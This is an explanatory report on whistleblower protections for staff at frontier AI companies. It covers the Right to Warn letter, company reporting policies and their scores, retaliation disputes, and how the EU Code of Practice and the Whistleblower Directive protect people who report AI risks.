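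An anonymous channel does not help staff who want to speak under their own names. The third request asked companies to support "a culture of open criticism" and let staff raise concerns about risk with the same three recipients and with the public, as long as trade secrets and other intellectual property are protected. An evaluator could write in a newspaper that her employer cuts its tests short, but could not publish the method for training the model.

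The fourth request is the boldest because it covers confidential information. The signatories ask companies not to retaliate against staff who publicly share such information about risks "after other processes have failed". They accept that people should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and that once an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should use it first. Until then, they write, employees should remain free to take their concerns to the public. This gives companies a reason to set up a good process, since they could then hear about a problem before journalists do.

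The letter is vague about dismissal. It explicitly bans retaliation only when a company hinders someone's vested benefits because of their criticism, or punishes someone for disclosing confidential information as a last resort. Dismissing an engineer for taking a concern to the board would surely breach the third request, which asks companies to "allow" staff to raise such concerns, but a company's lawyers could dispute this.

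### Trade secrets and security

Any right to disclose information could become a cover for stealing AI companies' secrets. Bullock and Arnold, who favour stronger protection, acknowledge that an overly broad whistleblower law might let disgruntled employees take technical secrets to competitors. Disclosure could also threaten security, since a worker who wanted to prove that a model could help someone make a biological weapon might publish the instructions that the company was trying to keep from the public.

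The signatories made a narrower request than the one described by Grassley, who supports AI whistleblowers. He said the letter demanded that companies exempt employees from their non-disclosure agreements, which would make both worries hard to answer. Under the third request, employees could criticize their companies publicly as long as they protected trade secrets. Under the fourth, they could publicly disclose confidential information only when other processes had failed or no adequate one existed, and then no more than necessary. A whistleblower with a working channel to a regulator could report the dangerous test result privately, without anyone needing to publish it.

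This answers the objection about theft fairly well, because none of the four requests would protect an employee who passes a rival the details of a training method. She is not raising a concern about risk. The answer on security is weaker because the proviso in the third request mentions only commercial interests. For instructions that are dangerous but have no commercial value, the only safeguard is the general advice against unnecessary release.

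The more serious difficulty is that the letter does not specify who judges whether a process is adequate or has failed. If the company decides, it can declare its own hotline adequate and punish anyone who goes further. But if each employee decides, the company has no assurance that she will wait for the board to finish its inquiry before she calls a reporter. The signatories also define risk broadly, from the worsening of existing inequalities to human extinction, so the fourth request might protect someone who published confidential documents about a product's effect on jobs. A narrower rule avoids much of this. Bullock and Arnold approve of a federal bill that would protect reports about substantial and specific dangers made to officials or inside the company. They acknowledge that it would not cover disclosures to the media and watchdog groups, or fears about highly speculative harms.

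Employers can also misuse the security argument. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed that the company admonished him after he sent its board a memo about poor cybersecurity, and later dismissed him for leaking information that contained nothing secret. *OpenAI #8*, Zvi's commentary on the letter and the agreements, warns that this is only Aschenbrenner's side of the story, but adds that OpenAI had not responded more than a week after he told it. If his account is true, OpenAI used security as a reason to dismiss someone who had reported a security problem. The independent recipient proposed in the second request would at least have given him someone outside the company to report to.

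### How the companies answered

OpenAI replied to the letter but neither accepted nor rejected any of the four requests. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said that the company was proud of its safety record, agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" and would continue to engage with governments and civil society. According to AIWI, she also pointed to the Integrity Line, a hotline where staff could raise concerns anonymously at any hour, and to a Safety and Security Committee that OpenAI had set up in late May.

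The hotline dated from April, so it was not a response to the letter, and it met at most part of the second request. The signatories wanted anonymity that staff could verify and a way to report concerns to regulators and an outside organisation as well as the company. Ziegler told CNN that it was "really hard to tell from the outside" how seriously the companies were taking their commitments on safety evaluations, given the commercial pressure to move quickly.

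Google did not respond to journalists' requests for comment. One signatory worked at Google DeepMind and another used to. AIWI records no answer from Anthropic to the letter, which no current Anthropic employee had signed. After people noticed in July that Anthropic's standard severance agreements also contained non-disparagement terms, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on LessWrong that the company had been removing them since 1 June. He said that anyone who had signed such terms was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce them against staff who raised safety concerns.

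OpenAI and Anthropic had both begun to meet the first request before the letter appeared. OpenAI acted after press coverage of its exit agreements. The first request is the easiest to meet because a company only has to stop doing something, whereas an anonymous route to a regulator takes work to build and could lead to an investigation.

### The complaint to the SEC

Some OpenAI staff also turned to existing law. On 1 July 2024, lawyers for "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers wrote to Gary Gensler, chair of the SEC, the US financial regulator, about a formal complaint their clients had recently filed with the agency. Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reported that the whistleblowers wanted the SEC to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage employees or investors from raising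 concerns with regulators. Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024) quoted a passage in which they urged the commissioners to immediately approve an investigation of the company's past agreements and to review its efforts to comply with the rules.

The complaint avoided the letter's central difficulty by alleging that the agreements themselves were illegal. The whistleblowers therefore did not have to show that any AI model was dangerous, or that releasing it broke a law. This approach also limited what they could gain, because the rules they cited concern people's freedom to approach regulators. Even complete success would not have allowed anyone to criticise OpenAI in a newspaper, or protected a report about a danger that broke no law.

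Five senators took up the complaint in July, writing to Altman to ask him to confirm that OpenAI's agreements no longer penalised employees for raising concerns, and to ask how the company was meeting its safety commitments. Grassley followed on 1 August, asking whether OpenAI had changed its agreements and requesting copies if it had. He also asked how many employees had requested permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, whether the company had let them, and how many SEC investigations it had faced in that time.

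AIWI found no public record of SEC action on the complaint. The agency usually keeps its investigations confidential, so it may have looked into the agreements and taken no action, or it may never have opened an inquiry.

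## Did companies that signed in Seoul set up reporting channels anyway?

The Seoul commitments did not include a reporting channel, but several companies described one in the safety framework they had committed to publish. Others put their rules in a separate policy on raising concerns or in a general code of conduct. By mid-2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all said they had some way for staff to raise concerns. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a dedicated policy, and no company had published evidence that its system worked.

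### Promises in the safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compares the frameworks of 12 companies, all of which had signed the Seoul commitments. Researchers at SaferAI, which rates AI companies on risk management, scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. SaferAI names six more signatories that had not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung Electronics also signed but appear on neither list.

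One of the 65 criteria is "speak-up culture". Judging by the researchers' reasons for their scores, a company does well if its framework gives staff a way to raise concerns, lets them do so anonymously and promises not to punish them. A framework that never mentions the subject gets 0%, a bare mention 10%, a partial treatment with few details 25%, a decent but incomplete treatment 50%, substantial detail with minor gaps 75%, comprehensive detail 90% and an exemplary treatment 100%. Firm commitments score better than phrases like "we may consider". One researcher gave the first scores for this part of the study, and two others checked them for consistency across companies.

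Anthropic and G42 scored 90%, Microsoft and xAI 75%, and OpenAI 25%. The researchers write that eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or lower, but that cannot be right, because only seven others remain: Amazon, Cohere, Google DeepMind, Magic AI, Meta, Naver and Nvidia. Most of these seven probably scored 10% or lower.

Anthropic made the most detailed promises. SaferAI assessed the May 2025 version of the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Under it, staff can anonymously notify the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the RSP, if they think the company is not complying with it. Anthropic also promised a policy that would protect these people from retaliation and send reports about the officer's conduct to the board. It also promised not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage employees, former employees or job candidates from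 raising safety concerns in public. This last promise comes close to the first request in the Right to warn letter.

A weakness is that reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who also approves decisions to train or deploy models. An evaluator who believed that Anthropic had released a model too early would be reporting to someone who had approved the release. She could go to the board only if she presented her concern as a complaint about the officer.

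The Emirati company G42 promised clear channels for reporting security incidents and compliance issues, an option to report anonymously, and prompt attention to reports. SaferAI quotes no promise from G42 about retaliation, although it marks OpenAI down for omitting one. SaferAI discloses that it helped to write G42's framework, which is a reason to give G42's score less weight than the others, though not proof that the score is too generous.

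Microsoft earned its score by opening its existing protected channels to concerns about its framework. xAI promised to protect staff who report that the company is not following its framework, and those who warn government agencies about "imminent threats to public safety". Among these companies, SaferAI quotes only xAI as protecting reports to a government. The word "imminent" limits the promise about government reports, since it might not cover a dangerous result from a model months from release.

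OpenAI's framework mentioned a whistleblower policy but did not commit the company to non-retaliation. SaferAI gave OpenAI 25% partly because it scored only the frameworks, and OpenAI prohibits retaliation in a separate public policy.

### What a promise in a framework is worth

SaferAI scored what companies wrote, and its researchers warn that companies may do better or worse in practice. xAI, for example, committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a developer normally reports them. The researchers also suggest that companies behind the frontier may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. The scores can also understate a company's protections. Google's general code of conduct, which SaferAI did not consider, prohibits retaliation.

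Companies can rewrite their frameworks, and each time they weaken a promise, employees have fewer breaches to report through a reporting channel. In February 2025 xAI committed to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain circumstances. By August it had changed this to "we may notify", so an employee could no longer report a failure to notify as a breach.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, after SaferAI had finished its assessment. In version 3 of the RSP, it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally and explained its reasons publicly at length. If Anthropic now kept training a model when the old version would have required it to stop, an employee might still think this dangerous, but it might no longer be non-compliance.

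### Company policies in 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) provides more recent evidence. The Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published this edition in July with evidence up to 3 June. The index compares nine companies, seven of which signed in Seoul: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral AI, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai, which signed as Zhipu.ai. Three of its 37 indicators concern whistleblowing. They cover how much of a company's policy is public, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up.

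Anthropic publishes its policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). In February 2026 it released a revised version internally to match the rewritten RSP, adding more channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. The informal route could help people who are unsure of what they have seen, for whom Beri and Baker wanted a separate advisory body. Anthropic's second policy, which covers breaches of the law and company rules more broadly, is internal.

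OpenAI publishes its Raising Concerns Policy, last revised on 12 January 2026. The policy explains which concerns staff can report, how to report them (including through a hotline called the Integrity Line) and how the company will investigate. It also promises confidentiality and no retaliation. The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* describes the revision as following similar steps by Anthropic and suggests that the two could put pressure on other AI companies.

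Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy of its own. Google's code of conduct lists channels for raising concerns and bans retaliation, and it applies to contractors and other members of the "extended workforce" as well as employees.

Meta's staff can read its Whistleblower and Complaint Policy, and its public code of conduct includes a summary. Meta told the Future of Life Institute that it was also developing a protocol for AI. Employees would be able to report, anonymously if they chose, that Meta was not complying with its safety framework, or that there was a specific and substantial danger to the public from catastrophic risk. The reports would go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. As at Anthropic, some of these people may share responsibility for the decision an employee is complaining about.

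xAI has published no policy beyond the statement in its framework, though it gave the Institute some details in a survey in late 2025. Mistral says that it has a formal policy and an anonymous channel, but it has not published the policy. Z.ai skipped the survey's questions on whistleblowing, and the Institute found no public policy.

### Scores for the policies

The Institute's staff also scored each company's policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items. They took most of the items from an international standard on whistleblowing systems, the International Chamber of Commerce's guidelines and the EU's whistleblower directive, and added some specific to AI. They based the scores on public documents and the companies' survey answers, and gave 0 where they had no information. The table shows the averages for the five companies with the most to assess.

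| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and who can use them | 8 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigations | 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Checks on whether the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Provisions specific to AI | 10 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| **Overall** | **5.7** | **5.6** | **5.4** | **4.7** | **1.0** |

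At the bottom of the index, signing in Seoul made no visible difference. Mistral and Z.ai, which signed, scored 0.5 and 0, the same as Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which did not.

Several items correspond to requests in the Right to warn letter. The first request concerned non-disparagement, and for that item the staff looked for an explicit statement that non-disparagement and confidentiality agreements cannot prevent whistleblowing about safety. Anthropic and Google scored 9, OpenAI 7 and Meta 0. OpenAI told the Institute that it no longer has non-disparagement clauses except where both sides have agreed not to disparage each other, the same exception it made when it released former staff from its exit agreements. It also said its confidentiality clauses could limit some public disclosures but not reports inside the company or to regulators.

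The letter's second request was for verifiable anonymity. Of the five companies, only Anthropic received any marks for a system that lets investigators and an anonymous reporter exchange messages securely. An unsigned note is often too vague to investigate unless investigators can ask which test or model version the writer meant. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta scored 10 for having an outside provider run a reporting channel, and Google scored 0. But the letter had asked for an independent organisation with relevant expertise, and a firm that runs hotlines does not necessarily have expertise in AI.

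On the fourth request, for protection when someone goes public as a last resort, Google scored 10, OpenAI 5, and Anthropic and Meta 0. Google's score was based on survey answers about a policy that outsiders cannot read. OpenAI told the Institute that it fully protects people who take a concern outside the company when internal channels fail. But the passage it cited protects only disclosures to government agencies that enforce laws or regulations, so an employee who went to a newspaper could not rely on it.

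The companies do better on dangers that break no rule, the main concern raised in the letter. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all said that their policies cover credible safety concerns even if nobody has violated a specific policy, and that they protect people who report in good faith and turn out to be wrong. OpenAI did not select misleading statements about AI capabilities as something its policy explicitly covers, and it scored 2 on the related item. An employee who believed that OpenAI had misled a regulator about a test result would have less to rely on than one at Anthropic.

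OpenAI did best on investigations because it was the only company to commit to deadlines. It says it acknowledges a report within seven days and gives an update within 30. Deadlines matter because the British workers who rang the advice line complained most often that nothing had happened after their report.

All nine companies scored 0 for checking for retaliation for at least a year after an investigation ends. An employer can hold back a promotion or leave someone out of meetings long after the investigation is over. All nine also scored 0 for measuring how well their systems work, and none had an independent body certify its system.

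These averages may be unreliable, because a company can raise its score by answering a survey and the Institute cannot check the answers against practice. It gave Meta 10 for protecting reports of breaches of the company's safety framework, although Meta says it is still developing the protocol for such reports. Google's score is hard to reconcile with a separate evaluation of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands, which, according to AIWI's *AI Companies*, placed Google's whistleblowing system among the bottom three. The two evaluations may have looked at different documents, and Google has not published a policy that would let anyone resolve the difference.

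### The campaign to publish the policies

*AI Companies* is the web page of a campaign by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) to get companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. AIWI launched the campaign in July 2025 at a National Whistleblower Day event in Washington. Supporters include WIN (2025), an international network of whistleblowing organisations, and some of its members. In its press release, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (2025) listed Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral as companies that had not published their policies. Only OpenAI had, and it did so only after the press exposed its exit agreements.

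AIWI distinguishes three levels of openness. At Level 0 a company says it has a policy and may give a hotline number. At Level 1 it publishes the policy, including who can report, what they can report, how the company investigates and what protection they get. At Level 2 it also publishes data on results, such as how many reports it received and resolved, how many people complained of retaliation, and what share of those who made a report later left. AIWI asks every company to reach Level 1 and would like them all to reach Level 2.

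AIWI argues that a whistleblowing policy contains no trade secrets, so a company loses nothing by publishing it, and that publication lets regulators, journalists and job applicants point out gaps. Manufacturers, brewers and banks already publish theirs. In a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% also published statistics on their cases. AIWI accepts that a published policy can be weak and that a company can ignore a good one.

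One possible reply, from Meta's answer to the Institute, is that all Meta personnel can read the policy and everyone else can read a summary. That serves current employees reasonably well, but it is less useful to people who have left the company or are deciding whether to join.

AIWI also found, in interviews with current and former employees and contractors of frontier AI companies, that many did not know or understand their company's internal system. Some suspected that a report would achieve nothing, or that the system was a trap. One person wrote that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire" about the procedures. Another expected subtle consequences for using an official channel, rather than dismissal. One former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken the company's whistleblowing training.

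This is the most direct evidence of how lab staff see these channels, but it is limited. The campaign page gives neither the number of participants nor a breakdown by company, and people who distrust their employer may be more willing to talk to a whistleblowing charity. The answers do match research in other industries, which has found that people stay quiet out of fear and because they doubt anyone will act.

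AIWI's argument for internal channels relies on better data from elsewhere, a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more reports tended to face fewer and smaller government fines and fewer serious lawsuits. The most likely explanation is that these companies heard about problems early enough to fix them, but well-run companies may also encourage more reports. A low number of reports is therefore not necessarily a good sign, which is one reason to publish other figures alongside it.

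The Information reports that one of the companies, which it does not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* adds that AIWI had been asking the company's employees whether they supported internal whistleblowing channels. Anthropic, by contrast, has since published its policy on breaches of the RSP, so two of the six companies now meet the basic demand at least in part. The campaign may not deserve much of the credit, because by January 2026 California's SB 53 was in force and the EU Code was in place, and both give companies reasons to write such policies and tell staff about them.

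The Information also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that the laws could expose trade secrets. However, Anthropic publicly endorsed one such bill, SB 53, in September 2025.

### How companies have treated people who spoke up

The Future of Life Institute also records disputes between companies and their staff. It had found no public report of a whistleblower or retaliation case at Anthropic since mid-2025. Its findings on Meta contrast with what the company's policy score might suggest. After Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, wrote a critical memoir, *Careless People*, Meta obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that prohibits her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, because she had signed a non-disparagement agreement when she left. She faces a fine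 of $50,000 for each breach. The institute's late-2025 edition includes Meta's defence that she signed voluntarily and must keep to the agreement.

Her case shows that Meta will enforce such an agreement against a critic, although it does not concern AI safety. A Meta researcher who had signed similar terms would have to consider that risk before speaking publicly about a dangerous model. The Institute's reviewers thought Meta's conduct "undermined" its reasonable score for policy.

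In the most disputed recent case, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, in early January 2026. According to TechSpot, which drew on a *Wall Street Journal* report, she had opposed "adult mode", a plan Altman announced in October 2025 to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. Sayidali and colleagues write that she had also raised concerns about child safety, and that OpenAI dismissed her within weeks of her objections.

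OpenAI gave a different reason. The Currency reported that the company dismissed Beiermeister after a leave of absence, telling her it was for sexual discrimination against a male colleague. OpenAI said that she had made valuable contributions and that her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised. Beiermeister said the allegation that she had discriminated against anyone was "absolutely false".

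Sayidali and colleagues present the dismissal as part of a pattern of AI companies silencing their staff. One of the three, Karl Koch, founded AIWI, so they are not neutral. Yet they concede that almost nobody could prove it was retaliation, and they think this uncertainty discourages others at the company from speaking out.

The order of events does not show OpenAI's motive. A company that wanted to remove a critic might seize on a colleague's complaint. But a company that received a genuine complaint would have to deal with it even if the person concerned had criticised a product, and the dates could look the same in both cases. OpenAI could also have had both motives, if it received a real complaint but treated her more harshly than it would have treated an executive who had supported adult mode.

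OpenAI holds most of the evidence that could distinguish between these possibilities. That evidence would include the colleague's complaint, the notes of any investigation, messages between managers about Beiermeister, and the penalties OpenAI had imposed on others for similar conduct. OpenAI has a legitimate reason not to publish much of this, because it also concerns the colleague. Beiermeister can deny the allegation, but she probably cannot show what her managers said to one another. The public account of the dismissal comes from unnamed people familiar with the matter, whose interests readers cannot assess.

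Courts and tribunals can hear witnesses from both sides and examine documents, and they do not always side with the employee. Victoria Woodall, a senior sales employee at Google in the UK, said the company retaliated against her and made her redundant after she reported a manager, whom Google later dismissed for gross misconduct. The judge rejected all three of her claims. In a separate claim, an AI engineer at Google DeepMind says Google dismissed him unfairly after he protested against its military AI work for Israel. Google disputes his account.

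The Level 2 figures that AIWI wants companies to publish would show whether OpenAI staff who raise concerns leave more often than their colleagues, and whether the company upholds any complaints of retaliation. They would not resolve individual cases like Beiermeister's. OpenAI already promises not to retaliate, but employees have little else to help them decide whether to rely on that promise.

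## What does the EU Code of Practice say about whistleblowers, and what does EU law add?

In the European Union, employees may have a way to enforce a company's promise not to retaliate against them. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the EU Code), a voluntary July 2025 document, mentions whistleblowers but commits companies to very little. The EU's whistleblower directive is binding, and since 2 August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. But the directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, and a company can build a dangerous model without breaking that law.

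### The Code and its signatories

The AI Act places duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, and further duties on those whose models carry "systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual calculations). Because the duties are brief and general, the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these companies, appointed independent experts to write a Code of Practice explaining how to meet them. The European Commission (2025) describes the Code's Safety and Security chapter as a set of "concrete state-of-the-art practices" for managing systemic risks. The experts who led that chapter, including Yoshua Bengio, assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would need it.

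Companies choose whether to sign the Code, which gives signatories a way to show the AI Office how they meet their duties. *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), an analysis by ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, describes the Code as not legally binding but as the default and straightforward way to demonstrate compliance. However, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a company that declines to sign can show compliance in some other way.

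By 30 July 2025, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic had committed to signing the Code and Meta had refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, also lists xAI as a signatory of the Safety and Security chapter, the only one of the Code's three chapters that xAI signed. All seven companies had signed the Seoul commitments. Meta must still comply with the AI Act.

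### Measure 8.3

Commitment 8 of the chapter, like paragraph VI of the Seoul commitments, addresses who inside the company is responsible for risk and what resources they have, but the Code is more specific. It treats as sufficient an arrangement in which a board committee or independent body oversees risk management and the executive who monitors it does not also run research or product development. An evaluator who thinks her manager hid a test result would then at least know that someone senior outside the product team is responsible for checking.

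Measure 8.3 concerns the company's culture. Signatories "will promote a healthy risk culture", and the drafters list seven "examples of indicators" of one. Three of these concern leadership, openness to challenge, and the incentives and independence of staff who assess risk. The other four, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full, bear directly on whistleblowing:

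- Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks, know the channels for doing so and understand the company's safety framework.
- Staff actively use internal reporting channels, and the company acts appropriately on their reports.
- The company tells workers about its whistleblower protection policy every year and makes the policy easy to find, for example by publishing it on its website.
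- The company does not retaliate against people who publish information about systemic risks from its models or give it to the authorities, if they have reasonable grounds to believe it.

The first two indicators are unusual because they measure results. A company could not meet them just by putting a hotline number on its intranet, since staff would have to know about the hotline, trust it and use it. In AIWI's interviews, many lab employees did not know or understand their company's system, and an honest survey would presumably reveal this. The indicator on annual notice is weaker because it does not specify what the company's policy should contain, so a company could meet it by sending staff a poor policy every year.

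The indicator on retaliation covers "any person" who learned the information through work for the company, which would include contractors and former employees, and it has no geographical limit. The person need only allege that the company's model poses a systemic risk, not that anyone broke the law. Retaliation includes legal action and negative evaluations as well as dismissal. A lawsuit like OceanGate's against David Lochridge would count if a signatory brought it against an engineer who had gone to the AI Office.

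The sentence is also awkwardly worded. It refers to a person "publishing or providing information" to "competent authorities". This more naturally covers both publication and private reports to the authorities, since nobody ordinarily "publishes" a document to a regulator. A worker could then go to the press first, which goes further than the Right to warn letter's proposal for confidential information. But a company's lawyer could argue that "competent authorities" limits both verbs, which would exclude anyone who went to a newspaper. The indicator does not mention a worker who only told her manager. If the company punished her, the evidence against it would have to come from other indicators, such as the one on freedom to challenge decisions.

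### The weight of an example

A signatory that dismissed an evaluator for taking a test result to the AI Office would not automatically have broken Measure 8.3. Signatories promise to promote a healthy risk culture, and non-retaliation is one possible sign that they have done so. The measure joins its seven indicators with "and/or", so a company can point to only some of them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reads the measure the same way, and gives periodic notice of the whistleblower policy as an example of how a company might foster the right culture.

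Two comparisons within the chapter suggest that this wording is deliberate. The glossary defines "including" as introducing the minimum that a term requires, so saying that a healthy risk culture includes not retaliating would have made non-retaliation compulsory. The chapter uses "examples" instead. Under Measure 8.1, on responsibilities, a company is presumed to comply if it adopts all the listed arrangements. Measure 8.3 has no such presumption, so a company that satisfies all seven indicators does not get the same assurance, and a company that satisfies none is not in breach for that reason alone.

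The examples still have some force, because the signatories agreed to interpret the whole chapter in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk. The AI Office could reasonably argue that a company that dismisses people for warning the authorities does not have a healthy risk culture, whatever its surveys show. It would have to make that argument about the company as a whole. The dismissed evaluator could not use it in her own case before an employment tribunal, because she is not a party to the Code.

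Outsiders can also use the examples as a standard. The Future of Life Institute (2025) quoted the indicator on annual notice when it assessed companies' whistleblowing records.

### How the promise shrank

The first draft, which the Commission published on 14 November 2024, was stronger than the final Code. According to a summary by the law firm Wiggin, companies were to set up whistleblowing channels and "appropriate whistleblowing protections".

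The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published that December, gave whistleblowing its own commitment, Commitment 18. Signatories with more than 50 employees would run reporting channels and protect whistleblowers as the whistleblower directive requires. The draft listed the main duties, such as having an impartial person handle reports, and encouraged smaller companies to adopt similar protections. Signatories would also tell staff about any whistleblowing mailbox that the AI Office set up.

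The second draft also listed six "potential" performance indicators. A company could show, for example, that it had an anonymous channel specifically for concerns about models with systemic risk, ran training or awareness campaigns every year, and recorded the number and subjects of the reports it received and how quickly it responded. AIWI later asked companies to publish much the same figures.

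The third draft, of 11 March 2025, no longer included the channels or the indicators. In Commitment II.13, signatories would promise only not to retaliate against any worker who gave information about systemic risks to the AI Office or, as appropriate, to national authorities, and to tell workers at least once a year about the AI Office mailbox, "if such a mailbox exists". A separate measure still mentioned internal reporting channels as a sign of a healthy risk culture.

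The drafters explained the change in notes in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Some participants had worried that a summary of the Directive might differ from the Directive itself and leave companies unsure which to follow. Several small companies and civil society groups wanted to keep the reference, so the drafters moved it to a recital, an introductory clause that helps readers interpret a text but is not binding by itself. Others objected that the Directive did not apply to companies with fewer than 50 employees. In response, the drafters derived what they called a "modest" non-retaliation requirement from the Act's duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk.

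That last step had the advantage of protecting workers who reported a danger even if no one had broken a rule. Commitment 18 had relied on Article 87 of the Act, which concerns reports of infringements, whereas Commitment II.13 relied on the duty to manage risk. Workers would have lost the promise of an internal channel but gained protection for the kind of report the Right to warn signatories cared most about.

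In the final text, of 10 July 2025, the non-retaliation promise is no longer a commitment. The drafters widened it to cover any person who reports or publishes, not only workers who report to authorities, but made it the last of the seven examples in Measure 8.3. They replaced the notice about the AI Office mailbox with one about the company's own policy. They also removed rewards for staff who flag systemic risks internally, which the third draft had given as an example of good incentives.

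It is not clear who wanted the last change. The second and third drafts came with notes on changes, but the final text did not. In a statement published with the final text, the drafters mentioned "challenging legal constraints" in general terms. One constraint may be that the Code exists to explain duties in the Act, and the Act covers how these companies treat their staff only by referring to the Directive. A company could have objected that a promise about dismissals went beyond the law.

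Companies had opportunities to object. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says industry participation shaped the Code "to a significant extent", and cites in its footnotes an article by Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati on how American firms were weakening the Code. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) records 427 submissions to the first consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second, and workshops for the companies that the Code would cover.

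But there is no direct evidence that companies opposed the non-retaliation clause in particular. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a five-page paper in the German parliament's lobby register, presents the case for companies that develop models. It proposes making external assessment optional, removing the reporting of near misses and dropping several other requirements, but does not mention Commitment II.13. The omission suggests that the clause was not a priority, though one paper cannot represent every company, and companies could have raised the matter in a workshop.

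Experts outside the drafting process would probably have preferred the stronger versions. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a survey published during the drafting, found that 66–75% of experts, depending on the type of risk, agreed that whistleblower protections would effectively reduce it. This was one of eight measures with notably wide support. Support for incident reporting was a little higher, at 70–91%. These figures reflect opinion, since nobody had tested such protections at an AI company.

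### The Directive and Article 87

A possible defence of the final Code is that whistleblowers did not need it, because the EU already had the Whistleblower Directive. A recital states that Measure 8.3 does not affect companies' duties under the Directive. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act and to the people who make them.

The Directive obliges each member state to pass its own law, so an employee in Dublin would rely on Irish law and one in Paris on French law. It protects employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants and shareholders who learned of a breach through work. They are protected even if they turn out to be wrong, provided they had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and concerned a breach within the Directive's scope. The Directive also covers reasonable suspicions about breaches that have not happened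 yet but are very likely to, and conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without technically breaking it.

A worker can report inside the company or go straight to an authority. Companies with 50 or more workers must run an internal channel, accept written or spoken reports, acknowledge each report within seven days and give feedback within three months. OpenAI promises an update sooner, within 30 days. The 50-worker threshold limits only the duty to run a channel, although the third draft's notes give the impression that it limits the whole Directive. An employee of a ten-person company who reports a breach to an authority has the same protection from retaliation as one at Google. Each EU country decides whether companies and authorities must accept anonymous reports, so the "verifiably anonymous" route that the Right to warn signatories wanted is not guaranteed.

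The Directive settles who decides that other processes have failed, which the signatories left open. A worker may go public if she has reported to an authority and nobody has taken appropriate action within the time limit, usually three months, or up to six in justified cases. She may also go public without waiting if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach poses an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that the authority is unlikely to deal with it properly. A court may still have to judge whether her grounds were reasonable, but she and her employer know the test in advance.

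Secrecy agreements are also much less of an obstacle. A worker is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if she reasonably believes the disclosure is necessary to reveal a breach, even if it includes trade secrets. She cannot sign away her rights under the Directive. If someone working in an EU country had signed exit papers like OpenAI's in 2024, the papers could not have stopped her from reporting a breach that the Directive covered, though they might still have stopped her from making general criticisms of the company.

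Article 87 has applied since 2 August 2026. The Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied a year earlier, so for twelve months staff who reported breaches of those duties could not count on Article 87. They might still have been protected if their report concerned a subject that the Directive already covered, such as product safety or data protection. The EU's Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act shortly before August 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment. Article 87 and the duties for general-purpose models are in other parts of the Act, so their dates appear to be unchanged. Some national whistleblower laws list the EU rules they cover, and a government that has not added the AI Act to its list may have left a gap that a court would have to resolve.

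### Reporting to the AI Office

National authorities receive most reports under the Directive, but the Commission is responsible for enforcing the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, through its AI Office. An employee who suspects that one of these models breaches the Act would therefore want to tell the AI Office. The Directive protects people who report to EU bodies on the same conditions as those who report to national authorities.

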